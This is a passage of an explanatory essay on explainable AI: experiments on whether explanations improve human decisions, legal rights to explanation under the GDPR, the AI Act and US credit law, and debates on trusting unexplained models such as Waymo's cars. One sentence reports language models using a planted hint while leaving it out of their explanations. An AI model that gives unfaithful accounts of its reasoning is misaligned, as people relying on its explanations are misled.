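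Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks where the AI was about as accurate as a person. The 1,626 participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered questions from a law school admission test. The AI classified 42 of the 50 beer reviews correctly. One group worked alone, another saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, and further groups also saw an explanation, such as the words that LIME identified as most influential. The researchers paid a bonus for accuracy above 90 percent, which nobody could earn by copying the AI.

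| Beer reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People with the AI's prediction and confidence | 89% |
| People who also saw its most influential words | 88% |

The difference between 88 and 89 percent could easily be chance. The results were similar for book reviews and law questions. People and AI together did better than either did alone, but showing explanations alongside the prediction and its confidence score brought no measurable further improvement.

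For beer reviews and law questions, the average concealed two effects that nearly cancelled out. When the AI was right, explaining its answer made people more accurate, and when it was wrong, the explanation made them less accurate. Their overall accuracy is

a × k + (1 − a) × c

where a is the share of cases the AI gets right, k is how often people keep its right answers, and c is how often they correct its wrong ones. With a at 0.84, an explanation that raises k by one percentage point does no net good if it lowers c by 5.25 points. For a bank that would be a poor exchange if the network's mistakes tend to fall on its largest loans.

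Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI misjudged a review, explanations improved people's accuracy by about 5 percent. Most people working alone had judged those reviews correctly, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants noticed the AI's obvious errors and began to rely on it less.

Participants' opinions again differed from their results. On beer reviews, 70 percent found the AI's help useful when it came with highlighted phrases chosen by a person, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only its prediction and confidence, but the highlights did not make decisions significantly more accurate.

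### Clinicians and a biased model

Most of these participants were paid a few dollars for tasks that meant little to them. Hospital clinicians, who diagnose patients for a living, might judge a model's reasons more carefully. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 states took part. In a survey, they read nine cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see image-based explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

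Clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with a normal model's predictions and explanations than without AI. That gain combines the benefit of the predictions with any benefit of the explanations. With a systematically biased model, clinicians were 11.3 points less accurate than without AI, and explanations did not significantly reduce this loss.

The clinicians had good evidence that something was wrong. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the biased models' explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which doctors know is no reason to diagnose pneumonia. The graduate students in the experiment with wolves and huskies did notice the snow, but they had studied machine learning and were asked whether they trusted the classifier. The clinicians were asked to diagnose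 a patient, and they may have treated the highlighted image as a pointer to the disease rather than as evidence about the model.

Specialists may gain little from highlighted images. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time alone, 87.7 percent with an AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent when a picture highlighting the important areas was added. The last gain, one more correct reading in every 125, was not statistically significant.

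### Explanations that persuade without informing

People may accept a prediction because it comes with a reason, without considering whether the reason is good. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and others had someone ask to jump the queue for a photocopier. For a small number of pages, "because I have to make copies" worked almost as well as a real reason, although everyone in the queue had to make copies. For a large number of pages, the empty reason worked no better than giving none. People seem to have paid attention to the reason only when agreeing meant a longer wait.

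People also tend to overestimate how well they understand things, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Many believe they know how a zip works, for example, until someone asks them to explain it. In 2021 Michael Chromik and others looked for this illusion in non-technical people who were using explanations based on SHAP, and found that the participants' sense of understanding fell once it was examined. A bank could test its own letters the same way, by asking a few customers to say in their own words why the network refused the loan before asking how well they understand the decision.

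Longer explanations can make the problem worse. Mark Steyvers and others reported in 2025 that people were more confident in a language model's answers when the explanations were longer, even when the answers were no more accurate. A tenant who asks a chatbot about her lease has no more reason to believe four paragraphs than one, unless the extra paragraphs contain something she can look up.

Language models can write such texts with almost no information about the prediction. *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) had three language models write 660 explanations of forecasts of a French household's electricity use. For some explanations, the language model received the shares that SHAP or LIME had assigned to each input factor. For others, it received only the forecast, the inputs and the forecasting model's accuracy. Two AI judges gave the explanations based on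 SHAP or LIME an average of 4.28 out of 5, and the others 4.24. The explanations without SHAP or LIME scored slightly higher for helpfulness.

We can't learn from AI judges how a homeowner would react. But the writers evidently didn't need to know what had influenced a forecast to explain it well by the judges' standards. Anyone can write that a household uses more electricity in winter because of the heating, and it will sound right whether or not the forecasting model used the season.

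A bad explanation can also do harm when the prediction is correct. Truss and colleagues cite research in which people who received correct answers with wrong explanations learned the faulty reasoning and kept it after they stopped working with the AI. A trainee loan officer could learn bad habits this way from a network that is usually right.

### Explanations written for a particular reader

An applicant, a loan officer and an auditor need different things from an explanation, and language models make it easy to write a version for each. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns SHAP's figures for a person's risk of diabetes or stroke into separate texts for patients, clinicians and data scientists. One language model plans the text, another writes it, and a reviewing model checks it against the figures and can send it back. In one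 case, the reviewing model rejected a text for a patient because it listed high blood pressure as a reason for a positive prediction, when the SHAP figures showed that it had counted against that prediction.

Fifteen people tried the results, five from each group, with lay people standing in for patients. Each read six texts written for their group and rated them from 1 to 5:

| | Lay people | Clinicians | Data scientists |
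|---|---|---|---|
| I understood the factors behind the prediction | 4.2 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| The explanation was useful | 3.5 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| It increased my trust in the system | 3.0 | 4.1 | 3.3 |

The diabetes model was right only 68 percent of the time and the stroke model 77 percent, on data where guessing would be right half the time. Musicco and colleagues see room to improve the lay readers' trust, but a neutral answer about trust seems sensible for models like these, and the clinicians' enthusiasm is more worrying.

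The lay versions differed in content as well as style. They left out the patient's measurements and moved factors a patient can change, such as body mass index, up the list by an average of 0.6 places. When another language model compared the texts with the SHAP figures, the lay versions scored 0.70 out of 1 for conveying whether each factor raised or lowered the prediction, while the clinicians' versions scored 1.00. Patients who want to lower their risk may be glad to read about their weight first, but they get a less faithful account of the prediction.

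AI judges preferred the system's texts for patients and clinicians over those of every rival system. The human readers did not see the rival texts, and nobody had to recognise a wrong prediction, so it remains unknown whether adapting an explanation to its audience improves decisions.

The evidence about which form of explanation lay people prefer is somewhat better. The review of medical imaging describes an experiment that randomly assigned 118 non-experts to one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations, which show an altered image that would get a different diagnosis, scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction than LIME or a method that traces a prediction back to the pixels. This agrees with Miller's finding that people want to know why one thing happened instead of another. However, the researchers used questionnaires, so the result is again about how people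 felt.

### What helps people catch mistakes

Truss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many experiments) which found that, on average, explanations improved people's performance in making decisions. How much this means for a bank depends on whether the people who saw explanations were compared with people who saw only the prediction or with people who had no AI. People who see an explained prediction also benefit from the prediction itself, and in Bansal's experiments that benefit accounted for the whole improvement over people with no AI.

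Explanations can also reduce overreliance, which is following a prediction even when it is wrong. Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argues that people choose whether an explanation is worth their effort. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Their overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much money they could earn. In rough terms, a person will check a prediction if

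chance that it is wrong × cost of the mistake > cost of checking

Suppose a loan officer thinks the network is wrong about one applicant in 20, and each mistake costs the bank $1,000. Checking a prediction is then worth up to $50 of her time. That is enough to read one line of a bank statement, but not to spend an afternoon studying a SHAP chart. If her employer never finds out about wrong refusals, she loses nothing by them and has little reason to check.

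On this view, the highlighted words in the beer reviews failed because they did not save participants any work. Participants still had to read the rest of the review to find out whether the AI was right. Bansal and colleagues observed that someone could easily stop at a highlighted opening sentence and miss a negative ending.

Explanations did make checking easier for the circuit boards. GPT-5.6 Sol's figures of 88.6 and 96.3 percent came from an experiment by Senoner and others, in which factory inspectors saw a picture of each board with the suspicious area highlighted. The pictures raised the share of faulty boards they caught from 82 to 93 percent, and the inspectors worked just as fast. Each of GPT-5.6 Sol's figures is the average of the share of faulty boards caught and the share of good boards passed, so the share of good boards rejected by mistake fell from 4.8 to 0.4 percent. An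 inspector can see whether a component is missing at the highlighted spot, but a neurosurgeon still has to interpret the highlighted part of a brain scan, which was already the hard step in reading it.

A warning may help people more than an explanation of the model's reasoning. In their last experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed some of their 800 participants a message saying that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These people corrected the model's inflated prices more than those who saw no message. Among participants who didn't get the message, those who could see the formula again did worse than those who couldn't, but the message essentially removed that disadvantage. The researchers think that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself. The message didn't explain how the model worked, and a bank could give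 similar warnings by having software flag applications unlike those in the training data.

It may also help people to commit themselves before they see the prediction. In the third experiment, about 1,000 people priced all the apartments before they heard of any model, then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model:

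weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. People gave the two-factor model with a visible formula no more weight than the eight-factor black box. But seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the price of the apartment with three bathrooms. That difference comes from comparing separate experiments with somewhat different procedures, so it is weaker evidence than the test of the warning.

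Showing people the case against a prediction had a more limited effect. When the AI's confidence was low, Bansal and colleagues highlighted the evidence for the alternative answer as well as for the AI's own. People then agreed less often with its doubtful predictions, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. People can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing a better one, particularly when they also find the law question hard.

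These results suggest that the loan officer should record her own view of the application before she sees the network's prediction. The bank could then show her the prediction with a confidence score, and a warning if the application is unusual. Any explanation should point to something she can check in a minute or two, such as an income figure that leaves out a new contract. None of these experiments tested that combination on real loans, so the bank should try it first on old applications, including some that the network got wrong.

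## What explanation does the law require?

The law gives many people a right to some explanation, whether or not it helps them, but it does not require banks to test their explanations on customers or loan officers. In the European Union, the right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, and from the newer AI Act. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit.

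### A phone contract for €10 a month

The main ruling on the GDPR right is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified as CK. An automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

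CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about how it had assessed her. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more. It had already sent her a score and a statement that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court ruled that this was not enough. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had complied, although it had told CK nothing new. CK went back to court, and the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires.

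There were also clear signs that the company's answer was wrong. The score it sent CK indicated very good credit, but the assessment behind the refusal had rated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

She would have learned almost nothing even from a true statement about equal weighting. Suppose a company rates people from 0 to 100 on their age, their address and how long they have lived there, averages the three ratings, and rejects anyone below 50. A woman with ratings of 90, 20 and 10 has an average of 40. The ratings count equally for everyone, so equal weighting can't explain why she failed and somebody else passed. It would be more useful to tell her that a rating of 50 for her address would have raised her average to 50, enough to pass.

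### What the court decided

The Court of Justice held that people in CK's position have a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of the result it produced for them. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The GDPR also lets people contest an automated decision and give their own view of it, which the court said they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for the decision.

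Under paragraph 59, a company can't simply send a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is short and clear enough. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges of data that produce each value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer. This material would be useful to an auditor, but the formula alone would not count as an explanation under paragraph 59.

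Under paragraph 61, a company must explain even a complex process, and the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. Under paragraph 62, the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. Because this wording is permissive and concerns a credit profile like CK's, judges in other cases may ask for more.

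Dun & Bradstreet could not use secrecy as a general excuse for withholding an explanation. Austrian law generally denied people access to information if it would reveal a business secret, but the Court of Justice held that a country can't decide the matter in advance. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the customer may see. Even if the customer sees less than she wanted, the authority or court can compare the explanation with the real calculation.

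### When the owner doesn't know the reason

The expert's list suggests that CK's score came from a formula with set values for each factor. If so, someone at the company could have described how it worked. The court did not have to consider a large network whose owner doesn't know why it rejected someone.

Paragraph 61 makes it hard for such an owner to refuse an explanation, but the judgment doesn't settle what the explanation must contain. On a generous reading, the owner can comply without knowing the reason for a decision, by finding a change to the inputs that would have reversed it. On a stricter reading, one such change is not a "principle", so the owner has to know something about how the network treats its inputs in general. A company that couldn't meet the stricter standard would need to use a simpler model or have a person make the decision.

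The judgment also doesn't specify which counterfactuals a company has to give, or how many. The bank in the earlier example could tell the refused applicant to pay off her cards and leave out the effect of her postcode. Paragraph 61 would still require it to tell her it had used her postcode. But a network with 300 input factors uses all of them, and a list of 300 items would help her little more than "equal weighting" helped CK.

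A company may also try to avoid the GDPR right. The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects, so a bank might have a loan officer sign every refusal. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice made this harder by ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. But the right would not normally apply when a doctor considers a network's diagnosis and then makes her own, or when a chatbot advises a tenant about her lease.

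### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person can ask an organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision that significantly affects her. She has this right if the organisation made the decision using the output of a "high-risk" AI system and she believes the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include assessing creditworthiness. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already give her the same right.

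Explaining a system's role in a decision may be easier than explaining its output. A bank could write that its loan officer considered the network's score together with the application form, and refused the loan mainly because of the applicant's card debt. That might satisfy Article 86 without explaining how the network arrived at the score.

It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. Most of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force a few days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the main high-risk duties. For the uses in Annex III, those duties now start on 2 December 2027. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's guide, lists creditworthiness assessment among the postponed uses. The amendment did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 86, which grants the right.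 Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, another law firm's summary, says that start dates stay the same for duties the amendment doesn't specifically address. On that reasoning, people have had the right since August 2026.

But the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is among the postponed provisions, so a bank can argue that none of its systems will legally be high-risk until December 2027. For high-risk systems already in use when the high-risk rules start, the Act will apply to operators only if the design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this exempts every credit network in use today, and a bank could remain exempt after 2027 if it leaves its network's design unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. For now, a refused applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR.

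### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The American duty covers only credit, but it is more specific. A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give her the specific reasons or tell her she has a right to ask for them. The duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision.

Regulation B implements the Act, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on it, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant won't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary's example is the age of her car. If a scoring system rejected the application, the reasons must come from that system, so the lender can't substitute more sensible ones from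 a loan officer. Listing the factors that lowered her general credit score isn't enough either.

But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It may write "length of residence" without adding that she hadn't lived at her address for long enough. Even if this reason is faithful, she can't learn from it how long she would need to stay there to get the loan, as she could from a counterfactual explanation of the kind in paragraph 62 of the European judgment.

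Lenders may also choose how to select the reasons. One accepted method compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Another compares them with the average for all applicants. Suppose a lender requires 65 points and an applicant has 35:

| Factor | Her points | Average for those who just passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 25 | 22 |
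| Debts | 10 | 30 | 18 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 12 | 20 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant is furthest behind on debts, by 20 points, but compared with all applicants, she is furthest behind on length of residence, by 15. The lender could lawfully give either as the main reason for refusing her. With only three factors, it can list them all. But the commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, so a lender that uses 50 factors and follows this advice has to leave most of them out, and its choice of comparison affects which ones she reads about.

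Both methods assume that each factor has its own points. A neural network doesn't assign points to factors, so the lender needs something like SHAP. The commentary allows other methods if they produce results "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes, but without points it is hard to know what the results should be similar to.

### Which American guidance still stands

The CFPB once gave lenders more explicit instructions about AI. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, a law firm's summary, explains that the 2022 circular required lenders to give specific reasons even when their models were too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. A 2023 circular barred lenders from just ticking the closest item on the CFPB's checklist of sample reasons if it didn't reflect the actual reason. According to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB issues guidance on notifying applicants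 of credit denials when using AI* (2023), lenders had to disclose the actual reason even if applicants would be "surprised, upset or angered" to learn what data the lender had used.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. According to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, the agency's general policy was to withdraw even lawful guidance and reissue it only if necessary to reduce the burden of compliance. The withdrawal didn't repeal lenders' duties to give their reasons, because those duties come from the Act and Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted.

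The CFPB has since revised Regulation B itself. The revision took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). The National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* does not list the duty to give reasons among the core changes, so the duty appears to have survived.

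However, the revision makes hidden bias harder to challenge. Under the old Regulation B, a lending practice could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group, even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. The CFPB removed this provision. An auditor can still count approvals by race or gender, but under the revised regulation the count alone doesn't establish discrimination. Mondaq notes that claims based on effects remain possible for home loans under the Fair Housing Act, and that state laws are unchanged. The revision may not last. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that two organisations challenged three of the changes in court on 29 October.

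Campaigners also want bank supervisors to do more. In November 2026 the group Better Markets criticized new AI guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The group objected that the guidance ignores the risk of models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Better Markets wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. American applicants already have a formal right to reasons, so the audits would probably add more than the guarantee.

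### "We cannot explain it" as a defence

A company that makes this argument in court may mean that its method is secret, that a customer couldn't follow the explanation, or that nobody knows the reason. The law treats these differently:

| What the company means | GDPR | American credit law |
|---|---|---|
| The method is secret | An authority or court examines the material and decides what the customer may see | The lender must name the main factors but can keep the formula to itself |
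| The model is too complicated for a customer | No excuse, because the company has to find a short and clear explanation | No excuse, because the lender can name a factor in a few words |
| Nobody knows the reason | Complexity is no excuse, but a counterfactual may be enough | The lender still owes accurate reasons, though the circular that applied this to AI is gone |

Article 86 has no exception for complicated models either. But a bank doesn't need a defence if the article doesn't yet apply to its system.

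Ignorance is a particularly poor defence in the United States, because a lender that admits it can't identify the principal reasons for a decision is also admitting that it can't comply with Regulation B. A judge could reach this conclusion from the regulation and its commentary, without the withdrawn circular. The same admission might do less damage in Europe, provided the company could still tell the customer what would have changed the result.

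Few lenders are likely to admit that they cannot give reasons for refusing a loan, because attribution software will produce four reasons for any refusal. It is harder to determine whether those reasons are right.

### Can a lawful reason be unfaithful?

An explanation that misstates the reasons for a decision breaks both EU and American law. The GDPR gives people a right to know the principles "actually applied", and American law requires lenders to name the factors "actually considered or scored". A convincing letter written by a bank's chatbot would not comply if it gave an invented reason, even if the applicant understood it perfectly.

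But an explanation can be true, and possibly lawful, and still leave out what matters most. The counterfactuals for white law students, for example, told them only about their exam scores. If a court accepted such an explanation under paragraph 62, the student would not learn from it that the network used race. The American rule against omitting a principal reason is stricter on this point, but it depends on the method used to rank the reasons, and the commentary's two methods can rank them differently.

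A lender may also send unfaithful reasons without knowing it, for example if its software generates them from a simpler stand-in model. Such letters break the rule on accuracy, but neither the lender nor the applicant has any reason to suspect it. CK did have a reason, because the company had sent her a good score after she was refused for bad credit, but most refusal letters contain no such contradiction.

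Somebody with access to the network could check a sample of letters by changing the factors listed as reasons in each one, separately and together, to see whether the score changes. A European authority could run this test using material that a company hands over under the secrecy procedure, and an American bank supervisor could ask to see the same test.

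## Can people reasonably trust a model that nobody can explain?

A lender may owe a refused customer an explanation even if its model has an excellent record of predicting who will repay. Some philosophers and doctors argue that a model's record matters more than an explanation, at least in medicine, because a patient is safer with a well-tested model that nobody can explain than with a less accurate one that people can explain.

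### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made this argument in 2019 using the example of medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before they knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Withholding either drug until someone could explain it would not have helped patients.

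London thinks people expect explanations from experts because they are thinking of fields such as engineering, where the causes are understood well enough to explain why a bridge will stand. Medical theories are less reliable, and acting on them has harmed patients. For a long time, surgeons removed as much breast tissue as possible from cancer patients because, in theory, this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually refuted the theory. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although most have a plausible theory behind them.

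London therefore wants regulators to approve models for specific tasks on which they have been shown to be accurate, much as they approve drugs for specific diseases. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", because a less accurate diagnostic model misses diseases that a better one would catch.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam doubt that current methods can explain predictions about individual patients well enough to guide treatment. For example, a map that highlights part of a lung doesn't show whether the model found disease there or reacted to something irrelevant. They recommend instead testing the model thoroughly on patients it hasn't seen, including patients at other hospitals.

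The comparison with drugs makes models seem more trustworthy than they are in some ways. An aspirin tablet bought today has the same active ingredient as the ones in the trials, while a company can retrain a network overnight. Drug trials usually assign patients to treatments at random, but developers often test models only on old records. The breast cancer program that had learned to recognise scan resolution would also probably stop working if a hospital bought a new scanner, which wouldn't affect aspirin.

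Nautilus describes an extreme case from 1996, when Adrian Thompson of Sussex University used software to design a circuit that could tell two tones apart. The circuit worked almost perfectly, but Thompson found that it relied on faint electromagnetic interference between neighbouring components. When he copied the design to another batch of components, or even changed the room temperature, it failed completely. Testing the circuit in a warmer room would have revealed the problem, however many tests it had passed under the original conditions. Validation can justify trust only under conditions similar to those tested.

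A review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, found a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. The distinction makes sense if a doctor can catch the model's mistakes. Whether doctors can do this needs testing too, since clinicians have followed a biased model's diagnoses.

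### Do human experts know their own reasons?

Defenders of unexplained models also point out that people can't reliably explain their own decisions. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had chosen the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it. Language models do much the same when they use a planted hint but leave it out of their explanations.

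Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, compared AI with people in 2017. He said that people decide first and explain afterwards, and that the explanation may not be the true one. Geoffrey Hinton argued in 2018 that people make up a story when they have to explain their decisions, and that regulators should judge AI systems by their performance. He later asked people to imagine choosing between a human surgeon who cures 80 percent of cancer patients and an AI surgeon that cures 90 percent but can't explain how it works, and asked whether the AI surgeon should be illegal.

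Most people would probably say no, but a patient should ask one more question before choosing it. Suppose the AI cures 95 percent of patients with a common tumour, who make up four-fifths of the total, and 70 percent of those with a rare one:

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

If the human surgeon cures 80 percent of both groups, a patient with the rare tumour should choose the human. The patient can see this from a record that lists the results for each group separately, without an explanation of the AI's methods.

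A patient can also question a human surgeon instead of relying only on her cure rate. He can ask whether she knows that he takes blood thinners, and if she had overlooked it, she can change the plan. This helps him even if she doesn't know how she really reached her decision, because he needs to know whether the plan is justified, not what went on in her brain. A chatbot can now answer such questions too, and the patient can check some of its answers, but a model that outputs only a risk score can't answer them.

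A surgeon has a reason to take care because she may lose her licence if she is careless. Penalties can't deter a neural network, so the people who chose, tested and approved it have to take responsibility, and patients need to know who they are.

Other surgeons can review a surgeon's work and say whether they would have done the same. Models are easier to compare, because a hospital can run two of them on the same thousand cases in an afternoon. London thinks it is easier to measure and improve a model's reliability than a clinician's. But a surgeon with a bad habit harms only her own patients, whereas every copy of a model has the same fault. Two models trained on similar data may also agree because they share a mistake.

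We rely on surgeons without requiring them to reveal the true reasons for their judgements, which is a good reason not to require it of models. But we do rely on being able to question surgeons, hold them responsible and get a second opinion. A hospital that replaces a surgeon's judgement with a model's has to provide substitutes for all of these.

### What 270 million miles can establish

Passengers in driverless taxis already rely on the cars' safety record without being told why a car changes lanes. In September 2026 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, reported that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. It said they had been in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 instead of about 1,026.

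Part of the reduction depends on an assumption. On Waymo's safety page, which covers the 221 million miles to the end of March, the company assumes that people don't report 32 percent of their injury crashes to the police, and raises the human rate to allow for this. With that adjustment, the rates are 0.71 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.91 for people. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.66, and the reduction would be

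1 − 0.71 / 2.66 = 73%.

So the cars do much better than human drivers either way. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, reached a similar result. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 81 percent fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. A passenger crossing Phoenix on ordinary streets has good reason to trust the car, whether or not anyone can explain its decisions.

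A passenger on a freeway had much less evidence to rely on. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

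The 82 percent figure didn't reflect this. The human crash rates used to calculate it exclude freeways, so it can't show that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers there. It also counts only crashes that injured someone. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reports eleven incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which, according to Waymo, caused a collision or an injury. The figure would exclude all eleven, even if a car nearly hit a road worker. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon, argues that such overall figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

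A safety record also reflects the software in use at the time. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. An update can fix a fault, add one, or have no effect. In late 2025, Waymo updated its software to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. American safety investigators are examining whether the update failed, and most of the violations came after it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

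The freeway problem had a similar history. After Waymo's cars entered construction zones in the spring, the company recalled nearly 3,900 of them in June and made changes. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the November incidents happened despite those changes. California's regulator could block the cars from freeways without knowing why they kept doing this, but Waymo's engineers need to know why in order to fix the problem.

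Averages can mislead passengers as well. To the end of March, Waymo's injury crash rate was 90 percent below the human rate in San Francisco but only 62 percent below it in Los Angeles. The percentages differ mainly because the human rate was three times as high in San Francisco. Waymo's own rates were closer, at 0.70 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.91 in Los Angeles. A passenger can judge her own risk better from Waymo's crash rate in her city than from the percentages.

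### A good score with a dangerous reason

The pneumonia study in Pittsburgh is the main objection to relying on test results. The hospital's readable rules included one that sent asthma patients home, and Rich Caruana and his colleagues inferred that the more accurate neural networks had learned the same pattern. An ordinary test would not have caught it, as some invented numbers show:

| Patients with pneumonia | Treatment in the hospital's records | Deaths in the records | Deaths if sent home |
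|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | Intensive care | 5% | 20% |
| Without asthma | Ordinary care | 10% | 12% |

A model trained on these records predicts a 5 percent risk of death for asthma patients. The hospital checks it against other patients from the same records, and it passes because 5 percent of those with asthma died. But when the hospital starts sending low-risk patients home, the death rate among asthma patients rises to 20 percent, and the prediction is no longer correct. Malioutov told Nautilus that without a readable model, "you could accidentally kill people."

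London replies that the model correctly predicted how likely patients were to die under the care they normally received, which was the question its data covered. The hospital wanted to know who would be safe without that care, and nobody had tested the model on that. London thinks the case shows why models should be tested on the exact decision they will inform. He adds that a readable model can make this mistake more tempting, because people who see a pattern tend to assume it is a cause.

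He is right about what went wrong, but his remedy would endanger patients. To test the model on the real decision, the hospital would have to send some asthma patients home and count the deaths. A doctor reading the rule could see the danger before anybody was harmed. Cinà, Röber and colleagues likewise argue in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025) that clinical validation alone can't prevent people from losing control of these systems.

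In 2015 Caruana and his colleagues described a type of model that makes such patterns easier to find. It adds up a separate curve for each factor, plus some terms for pairs of factors:

risk score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + g(age, cancer) + …

Doctors can look at each curve on its own. The asthma term lowered the predicted risk again. The age curve jumped at 86 and dropped after 100, perhaps because doctors treat patients in their late eighties less aggressively and make a special effort for centenarians. If so, these changes also reflect how patients were treated rather than the disease itself. Doctors can also correct the model by setting the asthma term to zero, which they couldn't do in an ordinary network because it has no single number for asthma.

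Reading the model worked here because every doctor knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. If the hospital had also given extra care to patients with a condition that nobody considered risky, the rule about them would have looked harmless. Hospitals therefore have reason to have doctors read as much of a model as they can before it affects anyone, and then to introduce it gradually and watch what happens to patients.

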